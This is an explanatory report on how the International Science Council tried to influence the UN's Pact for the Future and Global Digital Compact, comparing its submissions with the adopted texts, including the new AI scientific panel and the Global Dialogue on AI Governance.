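# The International Science Council, the Global Digital Compact and the Summit of the Future

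## The International Science Council and the UN negotiations it tried to influence

The International Science Council (ISC) is a Paris-based non-governmental federation of science academies, scientific unions and research councils. It has about 250 member organizations and calls itself the global voice for science. In 2023 and 2024 the Council lobbied governments negotiating the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging UN agreement of 56 actions. World leaders adopted the Pact at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024. One of its two annexes, the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), deals with digital cooperation. Governments promised in the Compact to create an international scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI) and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Council had no vote on the Pact or the Compact. It had contacts and consultative roles at the UN, most of them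 new, and the same chance to comment as many other organizations.

The ISC was formed in 2018, when two older councils merged. The International Council for Science (ICSU) covered the natural sciences and had worked with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, since 1946, according to *Two Main Science Councils Merge to Address Complex Global Challenges*, an article from CIPSH, the international council for the humanities. The International Social Science Council (ISSC) was founded in 1952 (International Social Science Council, 2018). Members of both councils met in Taipei in October 2017 and argued for two days over membership categories and voting procedures. They then approved the merger by 97.6% in ICSU and 90% in the ISSC, according to the International Council for Science's *Strategic Planning*. The founding General Assembly met in Paris in July 2018. The new body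 started with 40 international scientific unions and associations and more than 140 national and regional organizations, according to ICSU and ISSC's *The ISSC-ICSU merger process*.

The Council's members are organizations, not individual researchers. They include Britain's Royal Society, the US National Academy of Sciences, the China Association for Science and Technology and international unions for single disciplines, such as chemistry or astronomy. The members elect the Governing Board and pay dues.

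The International Science Council's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the Council as "financed principally through annual membership dues". The accounts in its *Activity and Achievement Report* (2025), which covers October 2021 to December 2024, put dues for 2024 at an estimated €2.97 million out of €6.11 million in income, or 49%. Dues were the largest source, but external funds came within €1,000 of the same sum. Grants over the report's period came from funders including the US National Science Foundation, the New Zealand government and Canada's International Development Research Centre. France lends the Council its Paris building free of charge and gives it €100,000 a year. Spending exceeded income by about €1.2 million in 2023 and €0.5 million in 2024, partly because the Council had planned to draw down reserves built up during the pandemic. It had only 24 staff in Paris at the end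 of 2024.

Peter Gluckman of New Zealand was the Council's president during the Summit negotiations. He took over in October 2021 and had earlier been the founding chair of an international network for science advice to governments. Robbert Dijkgraaf, a physicist and former Dutch minister, was due to succeed him in October 2026. The chief executive in 2024 was Salvatore Aricò, who had previously headed the ocean science section of UNESCO's oceanographic commission.

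### The 2021 strategy and the channels it led to

Gluckman and Aricò had both helped write the plan they were carrying out. In March 2021 Heide Hackmann, then the chief executive, set up a steering group to propose how the Council should work with the UN and other intergovernmental bodies. Julia Marton-Lefèvre, a former executive director of ICSU, chaired it. The group finished a first version that July, the International Science Council's *Draft Report on the ISC Strategy in the Intergovernmental System* (2021). The draft started from the Council's ambition to become the "go-to" organization for scientific advice at the global level, but it reported that scientists, policymakers and journalists did not know the Council well enough. It also reported that some members had few ties to policy processes, that some took little part in the Council, and that the membership had gaps in the life sciences,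 medicine, engineering and computing.

The gap in computing matters for any work on AI, and some later changes in membership did not help. The International Federation for Information Processing, which brings together national computing societies, is among the members that left after October 2021. The Council does have the world's mathematicians among its members, and it sponsors a long-standing committee on research data.

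The steering group also warned that the Council could give scientific advice, find experts for others or campaign for science, but that each role requires different resources and a different kind of legitimacy. It worried that people might take a non-governmental organization for an advocacy group. The tension between these roles was hard to avoid at the Summit, because lobbying over the text of a UN agreement is advocacy, however good the science behind it.

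The group made 13 recommendations. Four concerned the Council's capacity. The group advised it to map its members' expertise, train them in communication and brokerage, work with partner organizations, and take part in existing scientific bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Two more were for the Council to help scientists in national delegations and to encourage a coalition of governments that would champion science. Another four dealt with the UN directly and covered a scientific advisory mechanism for the General Assembly, Permanent Observer status there, a liaison office in New York, and a group of well-connected "ambassadors". The remaining three were about public understanding of science, the media, and research that crosses the boundary between disciplines and the world outside universities.

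Members considered the draft at an online General Assembly in October 2021. In a poll, 89% backed the Council's ambition to become the major mechanism for scientific advice to the intergovernmental system, 2% opposed it and 9% were unsure. The formal vote was on a resolution, printed in the International Science Council's *Report of the Second ISC General Assembly (2021)* (2024). Of the votes cast, 97% were in favour and none were against, which gave the new Governing Board a clear mandate. The Council has since said that its members adopted the strategy in 2021, but the resolution is slightly looser. In it, members "welcome" the recommendations and ask the Board to respond with an action-oriented strategy.

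Observer status is the recommendation with the least progress. Only member states can vote in the UN General Assembly, but a Permanent Observer has a recognized place at its meetings. The steering group wanted this status for the Council because it would bring visibility and better access to deliberations. Granting it requires a UN resolution supported by many countries. The International Science Council had no seat of its own throughout the Summit process, and at the end of 2024 it called observer status "a potential long-term goal".

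The Council's oldest channel, which predates the strategy, is the Scientific and Technological Community Major Group, which it leads with the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. The UN uses "Major Groups" to take contributions on sustainable development from sectors of society outside government, such as business, women and farmers. The International Science Council's *How we work* lists this role first among the Council's routes to influence. At the High-Level Political Forum, the yearly UN meeting on the Sustainable Development Goals, the Council can submit position papers, and the UN includes their executive summaries in the official documents. It can also propose speakers, deliver statements, and get scientists into meetings for which their own institutions have no accreditation. These procedural rights belong to the development goals process, however. For the Summit of the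 Future, the Major Group delivered a statement at informal consultations, alongside other stakeholders.

Governments formed the coalition, called the Group of Friends on Science for Action, in 2023. The Council says it "inspired" the group's creation. UN delegations often form such groups around a cause; they are informal and make no decisions. The ambassadors of Belgium, India and South Africa chair this one, and the ISC and UNESCO share its secretariat. The Council finds two or three experts to brief diplomats on a subject, and representatives of more than 40 member states have attended. The group was probably the Council's most useful channel for the Pact, because the diplomats attending represented governments that were negotiating the text.

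In July 2021 the steering group wanted an advisory body that would serve governments through the General Assembly, and it wanted the ISC to offer to be the secretariat. Two months later the Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced that he intended to revive the Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General. The recommendation then changed to supporting that board. Guterres re-established it in 2023, and the ISC and several of its members joined the network of scientific institutions around it. This gave the ISC a way to pass ideas to the Secretary-General's office, but not the central role it had sought, and the board does not advise the General Assembly as the group had proposed.

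Instead of a liaison office, the Council appointed a liaison person in 2023 to follow debates in New York and build relations with the diplomatic missions. That year it also created a Global Policy Unit at its Paris secretariat.

The Council reports "major progress on all 13 recommendations". That is generous, given the state of its bid for observer status. It also counts its patron, fellows and committee members as having filled the recommended role of ambassador. But the Group of Friends, the liaison and the link to the Scientific Advisory Board are real changes. All three date from 2023, so the Council was still building its presence in New York as the negotiations were getting under way.

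### Two negotiations for one summit

Both negotiations go back to *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation that Guterres published in September 2021. Guterres proposed in it that governments hold a Summit of the Future, and that they agree there on a Global Digital Compact, a set of common principles for keeping digital technology open, free and safe for everyone. The Compact would have its own preparatory track, with companies and civil society involved as well as governments. The Pact ran on another. (The second annex, a Declaration on Future Generations, had a third.)

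Each track followed the usual UN method. Two ambassadors, the co-facilitators, run the talks on behalf of the whole membership. They consult, then circulate a first full text, the zero draft. Delegations propose changes in a series of "readings", and the co-facilitators revise the text until everyone can accept it. The zero draft matters a lot because an idea already in it stays unless somebody objects, while a new idea needs a government to propose it and others to agree. The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia were the co-facilitators of the Pact and issued its zero draft in January 2024.

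The Compact started earlier and took longer to reach a draft. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a digital policy observatory's running record of the process, sets out the calendar. The ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden became co-facilitators in October 2022 and published a roadmap in January 2023. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy accepted written submissions from anyone until 30 April 2023. From March to June the co-facilitators held eight "deep dives" on single themes, one of them on AI and other emerging technologies. In May Guterres added a policy brief, whose suggestions included a high-level advisory body on AI. In September the co-facilitators summed up what they had heard in an issues paper. Zambia replaced Rwanda in October.

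The drafting then went quickly. In February 2024 the co-facilitators published a list of possible elements, which included AI as a heading but proposed no wording. They consulted member states on 29 February and other stakeholders on 1 March, and stopped accepting written input on 8 March. The zero draft, published on 1 April, already included an international scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Readings followed at UN headquarters on 5 April, 2 May and 16 May.

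An organization like the ISC had most of its opportunities to influence the Compact before the zero draft, when it could submit a text, speak at a consultation or take part in a deep dive. After that, governments negotiated the text, and an outside body had to persuade a delegation to argue its case. Anyone who wants to show that they put the AI panel into the Compact therefore needs a document from before April 2024 that asks for such a panel.

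At the Summit on 22 September 2024, governments adopted the Pact, with the Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations annexed to it.

### Another ISC in the files

*A Science Chapter* (2023), filed under "ISC" on the UN's website, is by ISC Intelligence in Science, a different organization from the International Science Council. It lists Declan Kirrane as the contact and is dated 30 April 2023, the last day of the open consultation.

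Both organizations advocate for science at the UN, so the resemblance goes beyond their initials, and they have had contact with each other. The paper's cover also carries the web address of the Science Summit, which takes place around the UN General Assembly. Gluckman, then the Council's president-elect, addressed the summit's opening session in September 2021 with a speech titled *Progressing the sustainability agenda*.

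The paper is about "digital science" and covers topics ranging from data protection rules and bias in data about women to telemedicine and wildlife monitoring. It discusses AI as a tool, for instance to help companies automate tasks or to help researchers find patterns across disciplines. At one point, ISC Intelligence in Science describes the Compact as a call for companies to align their digital strategies with the Sustainable Development Goals, which is not what governments were negotiating.

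## What the Council asked for, from October 2023 to the Summit

Half a year before the Compact's zero draft came out, the ISC published a discussion paper on AI, *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023). By then, UNESCO, the OECD and others had issued broad principles for AI, and governments had begun to talk about regulating it. The Council saw an "ontological gap" between the principles and actual regulation, meaning that a principle does not give a regulator a list of things to check. The Council thought scientists outside government could help fill this gap, partly because most of the voices on AI came from industry or from the major technological powers.

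It proposed to do so by maintaining a checklist of risks and benefits that governments, companies and anyone else could use. The Council had considered a non-governmental process for assessing AI, but settled on the checklist. It acknowledged that a "formal assessment process" might emerge elsewhere, and said the checklist could serve that too. In October 2023, it did not ask governments to set up a body to assess AI.

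### The submission on the Pact

The International Science Council's *Pact for the Future* (2023) is dated 31 December 2023, about a month before the Pact's zero draft, and the Council revised it on 7 February 2024. It has one section for the chapeau, the UN's term for the opening of such a text, and one for each of the five planned chapters. In each section, the Council argues briefly for science and ends with what it wanted the Pact to say. The Council defined science broadly, including the social sciences and humanities as well as medicine, computing and engineering. In the chapeau, it wanted governments to reaffirm that they would involve science in national, regional and multilateral decisions.

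For Chapter I, on sustainable development, the Council asked governments to back "mission-oriented" science, meaning large, well-funded projects in which researchers from many disciplines work with people outside research on a practical problem. It also wanted funders to move away from intense competition between researchers. The Council had a direct interest in this, because it was looking for funders for a programme of this kind. After governments adopted the Pact, the Council's paper *The ISC’s Science Missions for Sustainability* presented the programme as a way to deliver the Pact and cited the Pact as a reason to invest.

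The Council brought up AI under Chapter II, on peace and security. It argued that governments need scientists in their discussions to understand how new science and technology could threaten or support peace. Its examples were AI and synthetic biology (the redesign of living things for practical purposes). It described both as fast-developing technologies with "limited oversight, large implications in terms of misuse, and large potential benefits". It said scientists and policymakers worldwide must consider these matters through "active dialogue", and asked that the chapter emphasize the importance of engaging scientists "to identify and assess risks and benefits to peace and security" from emerging developments.

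The Council cited its October discussion paper in support, along with a 2023 UN report on the drivers of global and existential catastrophes. It wanted scientists to assess the risks of every emerging technology, including AI. The passage is therefore a possible starting point for tracing the origins of the AI panel, but the Council did not suggest a panel, members or a schedule of reports, and a few hearings with invited experts would have met its request.

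The Council's other two requests for Chapter II were about how science can help peace. It wanted the Pact to recognize that research can explain the causes of conflict, and that scientists from rival countries can keep relations open by working together.

Chapter III covered science, technology, innovation and digital cooperation. In this chapter, the Council asked governments to treat science as useful for every subject on the UN's agenda, to build trust in it, and to strengthen scientific advice at the UN and at home. It also asked them to carry out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on open science and to support national science systems in all parts of the world. It did not mention AI, digital technology or the Compact. The omission of AI is surprising, because this chapter was the natural place to raise it and the Council had published a paper on AI less than three months before.

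The Council prepared its section on Chapter IV, about youth and future generations, with the Global Young Academy, an international organization of early-career researchers. They asked governments to involve young scientists in the UN's scientific work.

In Chapter V, on global governance, the Council returned to the ambition of its 2021 strategy, a permanent place for science in the General Assembly. It wanted an "institutionalized science-policy interface" there, meaning a standing arrangement for bringing evidence into each stage of a decision. It listed six options for this and related parts of the UN:

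- a regular platform for scientists and policymakers during the Assembly's high-level segment, with parallel events in the regions
- principles for national delegations on how to consult scientists and other experts before they come to the Assembly
- more expert briefings during the proceedings of the Assembly and of the UN's Economic and Social Council
- a set of policy priorities before each Assembly term, with a call for scientific input on them
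- networks that draw on existing scientific bodies and recommend action, for instance on risks to the earth system
- better use of evidence at the High-Level Political Forum

The Council credited these options to "experts", but three of the six come from a 2023 briefing to which the Council itself had contributed. Espey and Casarin wrote the briefing for the Group of Friends, whose secretariat the Council shares. The options are modest. Most would change how the Assembly prepares and listens, and would cost little. The Council wanted the Pact to include a looser commitment to "enhancing and/or institutionalizing" the link between science and the Assembly. Governments could have met that commitment with almost any of the six options.

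The submission looks hurried. The heading above the passage on AI is about sustainable development and was evidently copied from Chapter I, and the requests for Chapter V begin "Chapter IV should". In slides for a 2024 meeting of the Global Young Academy, the International Science Council (2024) used the Pact as its example of a formal request for input and noted that such requests often come with "a short turnaround time".

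### The edits of 12 February 2024

By February the Council had a draft to work on. The International Science Council's *Pact for the Future* (2024), finished on 12 February, goes through the zero draft chapter by chapter and proposes 33 changes of wording. Member states' comments were due the same day, according to Digital Watch's *EU political parties sign election integrity code of conduct*, a digital policy news page that includes the Pact's calendar. Delegations therefore had little chance to use the Council's edits in their first written comments, though they could still raise them in the readings that followed.

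The Council's main complaint was that the draft did not distinguish science from technology. It held that the two have "distinct but complementary purposes". In its account, science helps people to understand a problem, compare possible solutions and make decisions based on evidence, while technology is one of the things they may then use. The distinction matters in a UN text because governments that promise to "harness science, technology and innovation" can keep the promise by sharing equipment or funding start-ups, without asking scientists for advice. The Council wanted a separate commitment to seek that advice.

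Paragraph 14 of the zero draft, in the chapeau, committed governments to digital cooperation and to harnessing the potential of science, technology and innovation. The Council proposed removing science from that phrase and adding a separate one, "engaging more systematically with science". In paragraph 92, in the chapter on science and technology, it asked for the words "as well as" between science and technology.

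According to the draft of paragraph 92, a strong link between science, policy and society was needed "to build trust in science". The Council agreed about trust but thought this left out the main reason for the link, so it proposed adding "and enable scientific inputs in decision-making". Where the paragraph mentioned the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, the Council wanted governments to state that they intended to engage with the wider scientific community as well.

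Two edits to the chapter on global governance were about how the UN works. The Council wanted paragraph 117 to include a commitment to "evidence-informed deliberations and decision-making in the General Assembly", through a better link with science. This reduced its December request to a clause and left out the six options. It also wanted paragraph 132 to ask governments to encourage "regular exchange with the scientific community for the purpose of horizon scanning", which means looking systematically for developments that may become important. The Council was doing some of this work itself, and its activity report lists input on horizon scanning for the Secretary-General's office among its outputs.

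The Council cited earlier UN resolutions in support of many of its edits. It cited one, General Assembly resolution 78/160 on science, technology and innovation for development, eight times. This is a sensible way to lobby, because governments find it harder to object to wording they have already accepted.

The Council gave AI less attention in February than it had in December. In its general comments on Chapter II, it repeated that scientists should help to identify and assess the risks of new technology, but it offered no wording for this. Its two edits to the chapter would have added "vulnerability" to a list of problems and committed governments to using science and technology for the benefit of peace. None of the 33 edits contains the words "artificial intelligence" or refers to the Compact.

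### Three statements with the engineers

The Council and the engineers' federation also spoke together through the Scientific and Technological Community Major Group (2023), which addressed the co-facilitators on 13 December 2023, before there was a draft. The Major Group asked that the Pact recognize the natural sciences, the social sciences and engineering in the chapeau as well as in Chapter III, and that governments commit to a better link between science and the General Assembly. It also wanted governments to make full use of existing arrangements, such as the UN's mechanism for spreading technology that supports the development goals. It said scientific advice at the UN depends on good national advice, so every country should develop its own advisory system.

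On 17 April 2024 the Scientific and Technological Community Major Group (2024) welcomed the attention to science in the zero draft, but complained that the text still treated science and engineering as a subject for one chapter. It also objected that Chapter II had too much about the dangers of new science and technology and too little about their benefits for peace. The Council had made a milder version of this point in February. The scientists were therefore defending the benefits of emerging technology at least as much as they were asking for oversight of it.

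By the summer, the Scientific and Technological Community Major Group (2024) mostly wanted to protect what was already in the text. It spoke again on 31 July, about the second revision, and urged governments to keep the language on trust in science, evidence in policymaking and cooperation between disciplines, as well as the passage on understanding and addressing the risks of new technology while sharing its benefits.

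At the end of the July statement, the Major Group noted that the draft used the phrase "science and technology" throughout, and asked readers to take it to cover "all STEM fields", among which it counted the social sciences. In February the Council had wanted to separate the two words, yet it co-signed this statement, which accepted the phrase. Perhaps the engineers saw less need for the distinction, or perhaps it was too late to rewrite the phrase everywhere. Asking for a generous reading was a weak substitute for changing the text, because the statement has no force over how governments interpret the Pact.

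The Compact's zero draft, public since 1 April, proposed an AI panel and an annual dialogue. The Major Group mentioned neither idea in the consultations on 17 April and 31 July. Both consultations were about the Pact, so the omission does not suggest that the scientists opposed a panel.

### The letter and the speech in September

In the last days before the Summit, the Council's appeals focused less on wording and more on getting scientists involved. Forrester (2024) wrote *ISC Fellows Letter to the scientific community* as chair of the council for the ISC's fellows, an honorary group of eminent scientists and policy figures. He told other scientists to prepare to help governments carry out whatever the Summit agreed. *Nature* published a shortened version on 19 September. The International Science Council's *ISC Fellows Letter to the Scientific Community* lists more than 200 signatories,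 including Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. Forrester mentioned the Compact once, as part of the Pact, and did not discuss AI. He was writing to scientists rather than governments, which had almost finished negotiating by then.

The next day the Council held a side event on science diplomacy at UN headquarters with about a dozen partners, including the missions of Costa Rica and South Africa. In *Building Bridges through science diplomacy*, Gluckman contrasted the present with the Cold War, when scientific cooperation helped produce agreements such as the Antarctic Treaty. Governments now tie science more closely to their economic and strategic interests, he said, and restrict exchange with rivals. Meanwhile, AI, synthetic biology and quantum technology cross borders, and the companies behind much new technology "largely avoid both national and transnational regulation".

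This was blunter than the "limited oversight" of the December submission, but Gluckman's remedy was mainly diplomatic. He wanted more countries to put science advisers in their foreign ministries, and more support for "track 2" diplomacy, in which experts from different countries talk unofficially alongside official negotiations. He also asked governments to make scientists a partner "rather than simply a tokenistic afterthought". He did not mention the AI panel that world leaders were to approve two days later. The event's recommendations, in the International Science Council's *Building Bridges through Science Diplomacy* (2024), are similarly general. They include investment in international research and more forums where scientists meet policymakers, businesses and Indigenous communities, but nothing specific to AI.

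### The nearest thing to a submission on the Compact

The ISC appears never to have sent the Compact's negotiators a text of its own, although it had the chance. The Royal Society (2023), a Council member, submitted a response to the open consultation in April 2023. The stakeholder consultation of 1 March 2024 came less than three weeks after the Council had finished its edits to the Pact. With a small staff and a new office for global policy, the Council may have decided that it could follow only one of the two negotiations closely.

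The text that comes closest is a joint one, the *Action Plan for a Sustainable Planet in the Digital Age* (2022). The Coalition for Digital Environmental Sustainability (CODES) wrote it partly to inform the Compact's priorities, and it is among the Compact submissions on the UN's website. The Council is a founding "co-champion" of CODES, an alliance formed in 2021 to make digital technology less harmful, and more useful, to the environment. The other six founders include the UN's environment and development programmes, the German Environment Agency, Kenya's environment ministry and the research network Future Earth, which listed the plan in its own submission.

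The plan proposes nine initiatives, such as common standards for counting the greenhouse gases of digital companies and digital "passports" that record a product's environmental impact. Another is a World Commission on Sustainability in the Digital Age, which would carry out or draw on research and make "science-driven recommendations". This proposal looks more like a forerunner of the AI panel than anything else with the Council's name on it, because it called for an international body to give science-based advice and went to the people preparing the Compact. But the commission's subject would have been sustainability, and the plan's overview mentions AI computing, together with blockchain, as a heavy user of energy. The plan also came from seven founders and a long consultation, so the Council could claim only a share of the idea.

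CODES kept working on the Compact after that. Its September 2024 slides reported that it had made "written and oral contributions" to the process (CODES, 2024). On 20 September it held a side event in New York on AI, digital sustainability and the Compact, which the International Science Council's *UN Summit of the Future* (2024) advertised. The organizers wanted to discuss how to carry out the Compact's principle on environmental sustainability and to present a UN Environment Programme brief on sustainable AI. They were concerned with the energy, water and minerals AI uses and the waste it leaves. Sustainability in the Digital Age, another co-champion, later confirmed that an event on these subjects took place. The event was about follow-up and took place two days before the Compact's adoption, too late to change the text.

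The Council later linked itself to the Compact's contents through the CODES coalition. The Council's *ISC supports the COP29 Declaration on Green Digital Action* (2024) credits CODES with getting its message on digital sustainability into the Compact, but makes no such claim about the AI panel.

The International Science Council may have discussed AI with diplomats without producing a public text. The Council says in its activity report that its partnerships helped scientists take part in UN work on AI through the African Group, the bloc of African member states. It does not say there when this happened or what the scientists advised.

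## What governments adopted in September 2024 and how much of it the Council can claim

The General Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes as a single resolution, without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024). But a group of countries including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria had proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty, which would also have played down the role of civil society and companies. Global Issues reported in *Pact for the Future* (2024) that the Assembly decided not to act on it. Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* reports that close observers had feared until late that governments would not adopt the Compact.

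### The two AI commitments

AI is the subject of the last of the Compact's five objectives. Both commitments are in paragraph 56 of the Compact, which is annexed to the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future*. Governments promised to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "within the United Nations" to promote scientific understanding of AI through evidence-based assessments of its impacts, risks and opportunities. The panel should be multidisciplinary, have "balanced geographic representation", and draw on existing initiatives and research networks. Governments did not specify its size, who would choose its members, or how often and to whom it would report.

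They also promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for governments "and all relevant stakeholders", to be held in the margins of existing UN conferences rather than at a new summit. Paragraph 56 gives the Dialogue no agenda, so readers have to infer its purpose from paragraph 55, where governments listed what they wanted to do about AI: assess where it is heading, make national approaches to governance more compatible by sharing good practice, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency and human oversight. The Dialogue fits best with the sharing of practice.

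To settle the rest, governments used paragraph 57 to ask the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, during the session that ran until September 2025. The co-facilitators would negotiate terms of reference for both bodies with governments, consult others, and bring the result to the Assembly. In September 2024, then, governments had promised a panel and agreed on a procedure for setting its terms, but not on the terms themselves. The talks opened on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, and ended with a resolution that August.

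### What changed after the April draft

The Compact's co-facilitators had been much more specific in their zero draft of 1 April, which Digital Watch reproduces in full.

| | Zero draft, April 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's reports | Every six months, with early warning if necessary | No schedule, no early warning |
| Panel's other tasks | Common methods of assessment, definitions and taxonomies; academic partnerships | None listed |
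| Panel's membership | No rule | Balanced geographic representation |
| Dialogue | Annual, among experts from civil society, universities, companies and government AI safety institutes | No frequency; governments and all relevant stakeholders |
| Money | A Global Fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025 | The Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing |
| UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Important" |
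| Review of the Compact | Every two years from the 80th session | One high-level meeting in the 82nd session (2027–28) |

The early warning function is probably the most serious loss. It would have given the panel a reason to speak up between reports if its members saw a new danger. The six-month interval mattered too, because a report on AI goes out of date quickly. Governments could still restore either when they negotiated the terms of reference, but they no longer had to.

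In April the Dialogue was planned as a meeting of experts, at which AI safety institutes "or other equivalent offices" would represent governments. Few countries had such an institute. In the adopted text, governments are the main participants and every country can take part on equal terms, which may be why so many of them accepted the change. The change also makes a technical discussion of safety standards less likely.

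The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* describes a text that became vaguer with each revision so that more governments could accept it. This is mostly right for the AI commitments. The April draft, for example, would have committed governments "to adhere to" UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, while the September text only commits them to take it into account. But a few changes made the text more specific. The September version added "Independent" to the panel's name and a reference to "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

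### Where the panel and the Dialogue came from

The idea of a shared assessment of AI was in the Compact process well before the draft. When the co-facilitators summed up their consultations in September 2023, they noted a "need to further a common understanding of the risks" of AI, according to Digital Watch, but there was no institution to meet that need.

The institution almost certainly came from the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Guterres had raised the idea of such a body in his May 2023 policy brief and set it up that October. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in December 2023 and listed the functions that international AI governance would need, beginning with a regular assessment of AI's future directions and implications. The report compared this function to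 the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and suggested that experts report about every six months.

The Compact's zero draft followed a little over three months later and included a scientific panel and the same six-month interval. Governments dropped the interval during the negotiations, but in paragraph 55 they still undertook to assess "the future directions and implications" of AI systems, wording very close to the Advisory Body's.

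The Advisory Body published its final report in September 2024, days before the Summit. Its members recommended, among other things, an international scientific panel on AI and a global network for building AI capacity. They presented these proposals at a Summit event, which Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* summarizes. By then the panel had been in the draft Compact for more than five months, so the final report may have added support for the idea but did not introduce it. The Advisory Body's name appears only once in the Compact's AI section, in the paragraph on financing.

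Neither the zero draft nor the adopted text mentions the IPCC in its AI section. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, describes the AI panel as partly modelled on the IPCC. In both, scientists are meant to assess existing research so that governments can start from common facts. But the IPCC takes years over each major assessment, and governments approve its summaries line by line. A panel that reports twice a year could hardly work like that. The Compact left open, among other questions, whether governments would have any say over the AI panel's findings.

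The Dialogue has more mixed origins. Guterres had proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum in his policy brief, partly to help countries learn from one another about digital governance. The April draft also linked the Dialogue to the national AI Safety Summits, which Britain started in November 2023.

Governments had meanwhile begun to agree on AI elsewhere at the UN. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and on 1 July it adopted another on building AI capacity. The South Centre (2025), a research organization of developing countries, calls them the first truly global efforts towards regulating AI at the UN in *Global Digital Compact*. Neither resolution is likely to be the source of the panel, because the Advisory Body had already proposed it. But they may have influenced the rest of the section, since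 the adopted Compact has four paragraphs on AI capacity-building and repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

### Science in the Pact itself

The Pact's third chapter contains six actions on science, technology and innovation. In Action 28, governments decided to build trust in science, use more scientific evidence in policymaking, address complex problems through interdisciplinary collaboration, and make it easier for talented people to move between countries without causing a brain drain from poorer ones. Action 29, the longest, is about giving developing countries more training, research funding, investment and access to technology, along with support for open science. Action 30 is about science and human rights, including the freedom and safety of researchers. Action 31 is about women and girls, and Action 32 is about Indigenous and local knowledge. In Action 33, governments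 asked the Secretary-General to strengthen the UN's ability to use science and technology, including for foresight.

Most of this is about who gets access to technology and who benefits from it. Those were the priorities of developing countries, which have a large majority in the General Assembly. Scientific advice to governments, the Council's main subject, appears in one item of Action 28 and part of Action 33.

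AI also appears in the Pact's chapter on peace and security, where the Council had raised it. The zero draft of 26 January 2024 would have committed governments to developing norms and rules for military uses of AI, with the involvement of industry, academia and civil society. In the adopted Action 27, they agreed only to "continue to assess" the risks and opportunities of military AI, in consultation with "relevant stakeholders". The Council had wanted scientists to help assess such risks, but Action 27 no longer mentions academia.

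### Four edits, from draft to outcome

The Council's edits of 12 February 2024 are hard to trace word by word. By the second revision of 17 July, the co-facilitators had recast the text as numbered actions, and many of the paragraphs the Council had edited no longer existed in the same form. But four of the edits concerned the Council's main aims, and the substance of each can still be traced.

| Zero draft | What the ISC proposed | Adopted text | Result |
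|---|---|---|---|
| Para. 14, chapeau | A separate promise to engage with science | "Science, technology and innovation" as one phrase; no separate promise | Absent |
| Para. 92, science chapter | Scientific input to decisions as a stated aim; science set apart from technology; engagement with the wider scientific community | More use of "scientific knowledge" in policymaking; partnerships with "academic communities"; no separation of science from technology | Adopted in part |
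| Para. 117, General Assembly | Evidence-informed decisions in the Assembly | Nothing on science or evidence in Action 42, on the Assembly | Absent |
| Para. 132, global shocks | Regular exchange with scientists for horizon scanning | Foresight within the UN in Actions 33 and 45, with no mention there of exchange with scientists | Adopted in part, in other actions |

"Adopted in part" is generous in both cases. The zero draft already included strategic foresight among the skills the UN should develop, so governments did not need the Council to suggest it. For paragraph 92, the January text read, "We undertake to increase the use of science and scientific evidence in policymaking." In September governments added only "scientific knowledge" to that list.

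In its February edits, the International Science Council proposed adding "scientific knowledge" to paragraphs 91 and 97, on either side of this one. The phrase's appearance here could reflect the Council's influence, but it is so common in UN documents that any delegation might have suggested it.

The Pact's chapeau also matches a Council request in a small way. The Council had wanted governments to specify what they meant by "advances", and the adopted text refers to "advances in knowledge, science, technology and innovation". The January draft mentioned only knowledge and technology at that point. The final version added science, but within the combined phrase that the Council had tried to break up.

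The Council's losses are easier to identify. In its February comments, it listed what it wanted governments to keep in the science chapter: science for sustainable development, transdisciplinary collaboration, a strong link between science, policy and society, trust in science, and science advisory bodies. Governments kept the passages on development and trust, and some of the language on collaboration. They removed the language on the link between science, policy and society, along with a sentence encouraging the UN to build closer ties with national and multilateral advisory bodies. They also changed "welcome" to "take note" in the reference to the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which is less supportive in UN usage. On scientific advice, the chapter was weaker in September than in January, before the Council proposed its edits.

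Governments adopted none of the Council's edit to paragraph 117. They also dropped the sentence the Council had wanted to add its clause to, which was about reviewing how the Assembly organizes its work. The adopted text of Action 42 covers the Assembly's authority, its part in peace and security, and the choice of the next Secretary-General. This was the most important of the four edits for the Council, because its strategy since 2021 had aimed at a permanent place for science in the Assembly.

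### The Council's claims about the Pact

In its reporting on these years, the International Science Council credits its submissions with the Pact's chapter on science, technology and digital cooperation, and the Group of Friends with the wording on science-informed decisions.

If the first claim means that the chapter exists because of the Council's submissions, the Council's own submission dated 31 December 2023 is evidence against it. That paper already has a section headed "Science, technology and innovation and digital cooperation", the exact title governments later adopted. The Council was commenting on a chapter that others had planned. The Major Group had already referred to Chapter III in its statement of 13 December. The Council may have argued for such a chapter in conversation earlier in 2023, but then its submissions would not be the reason the chapter exists.

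The Council has a stronger claim to have influenced what the co-facilitators put in the chapter. They invited written contributions from non-governmental organizations and others before writing the zero draft, according to the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Zero Draft*. Paragraph 92 of that draft has much in common with the Council's requests, including evidence in policymaking, trust in science, work across disciplines and stronger scientific advice. It matches those requests more closely than anything in the later edits.

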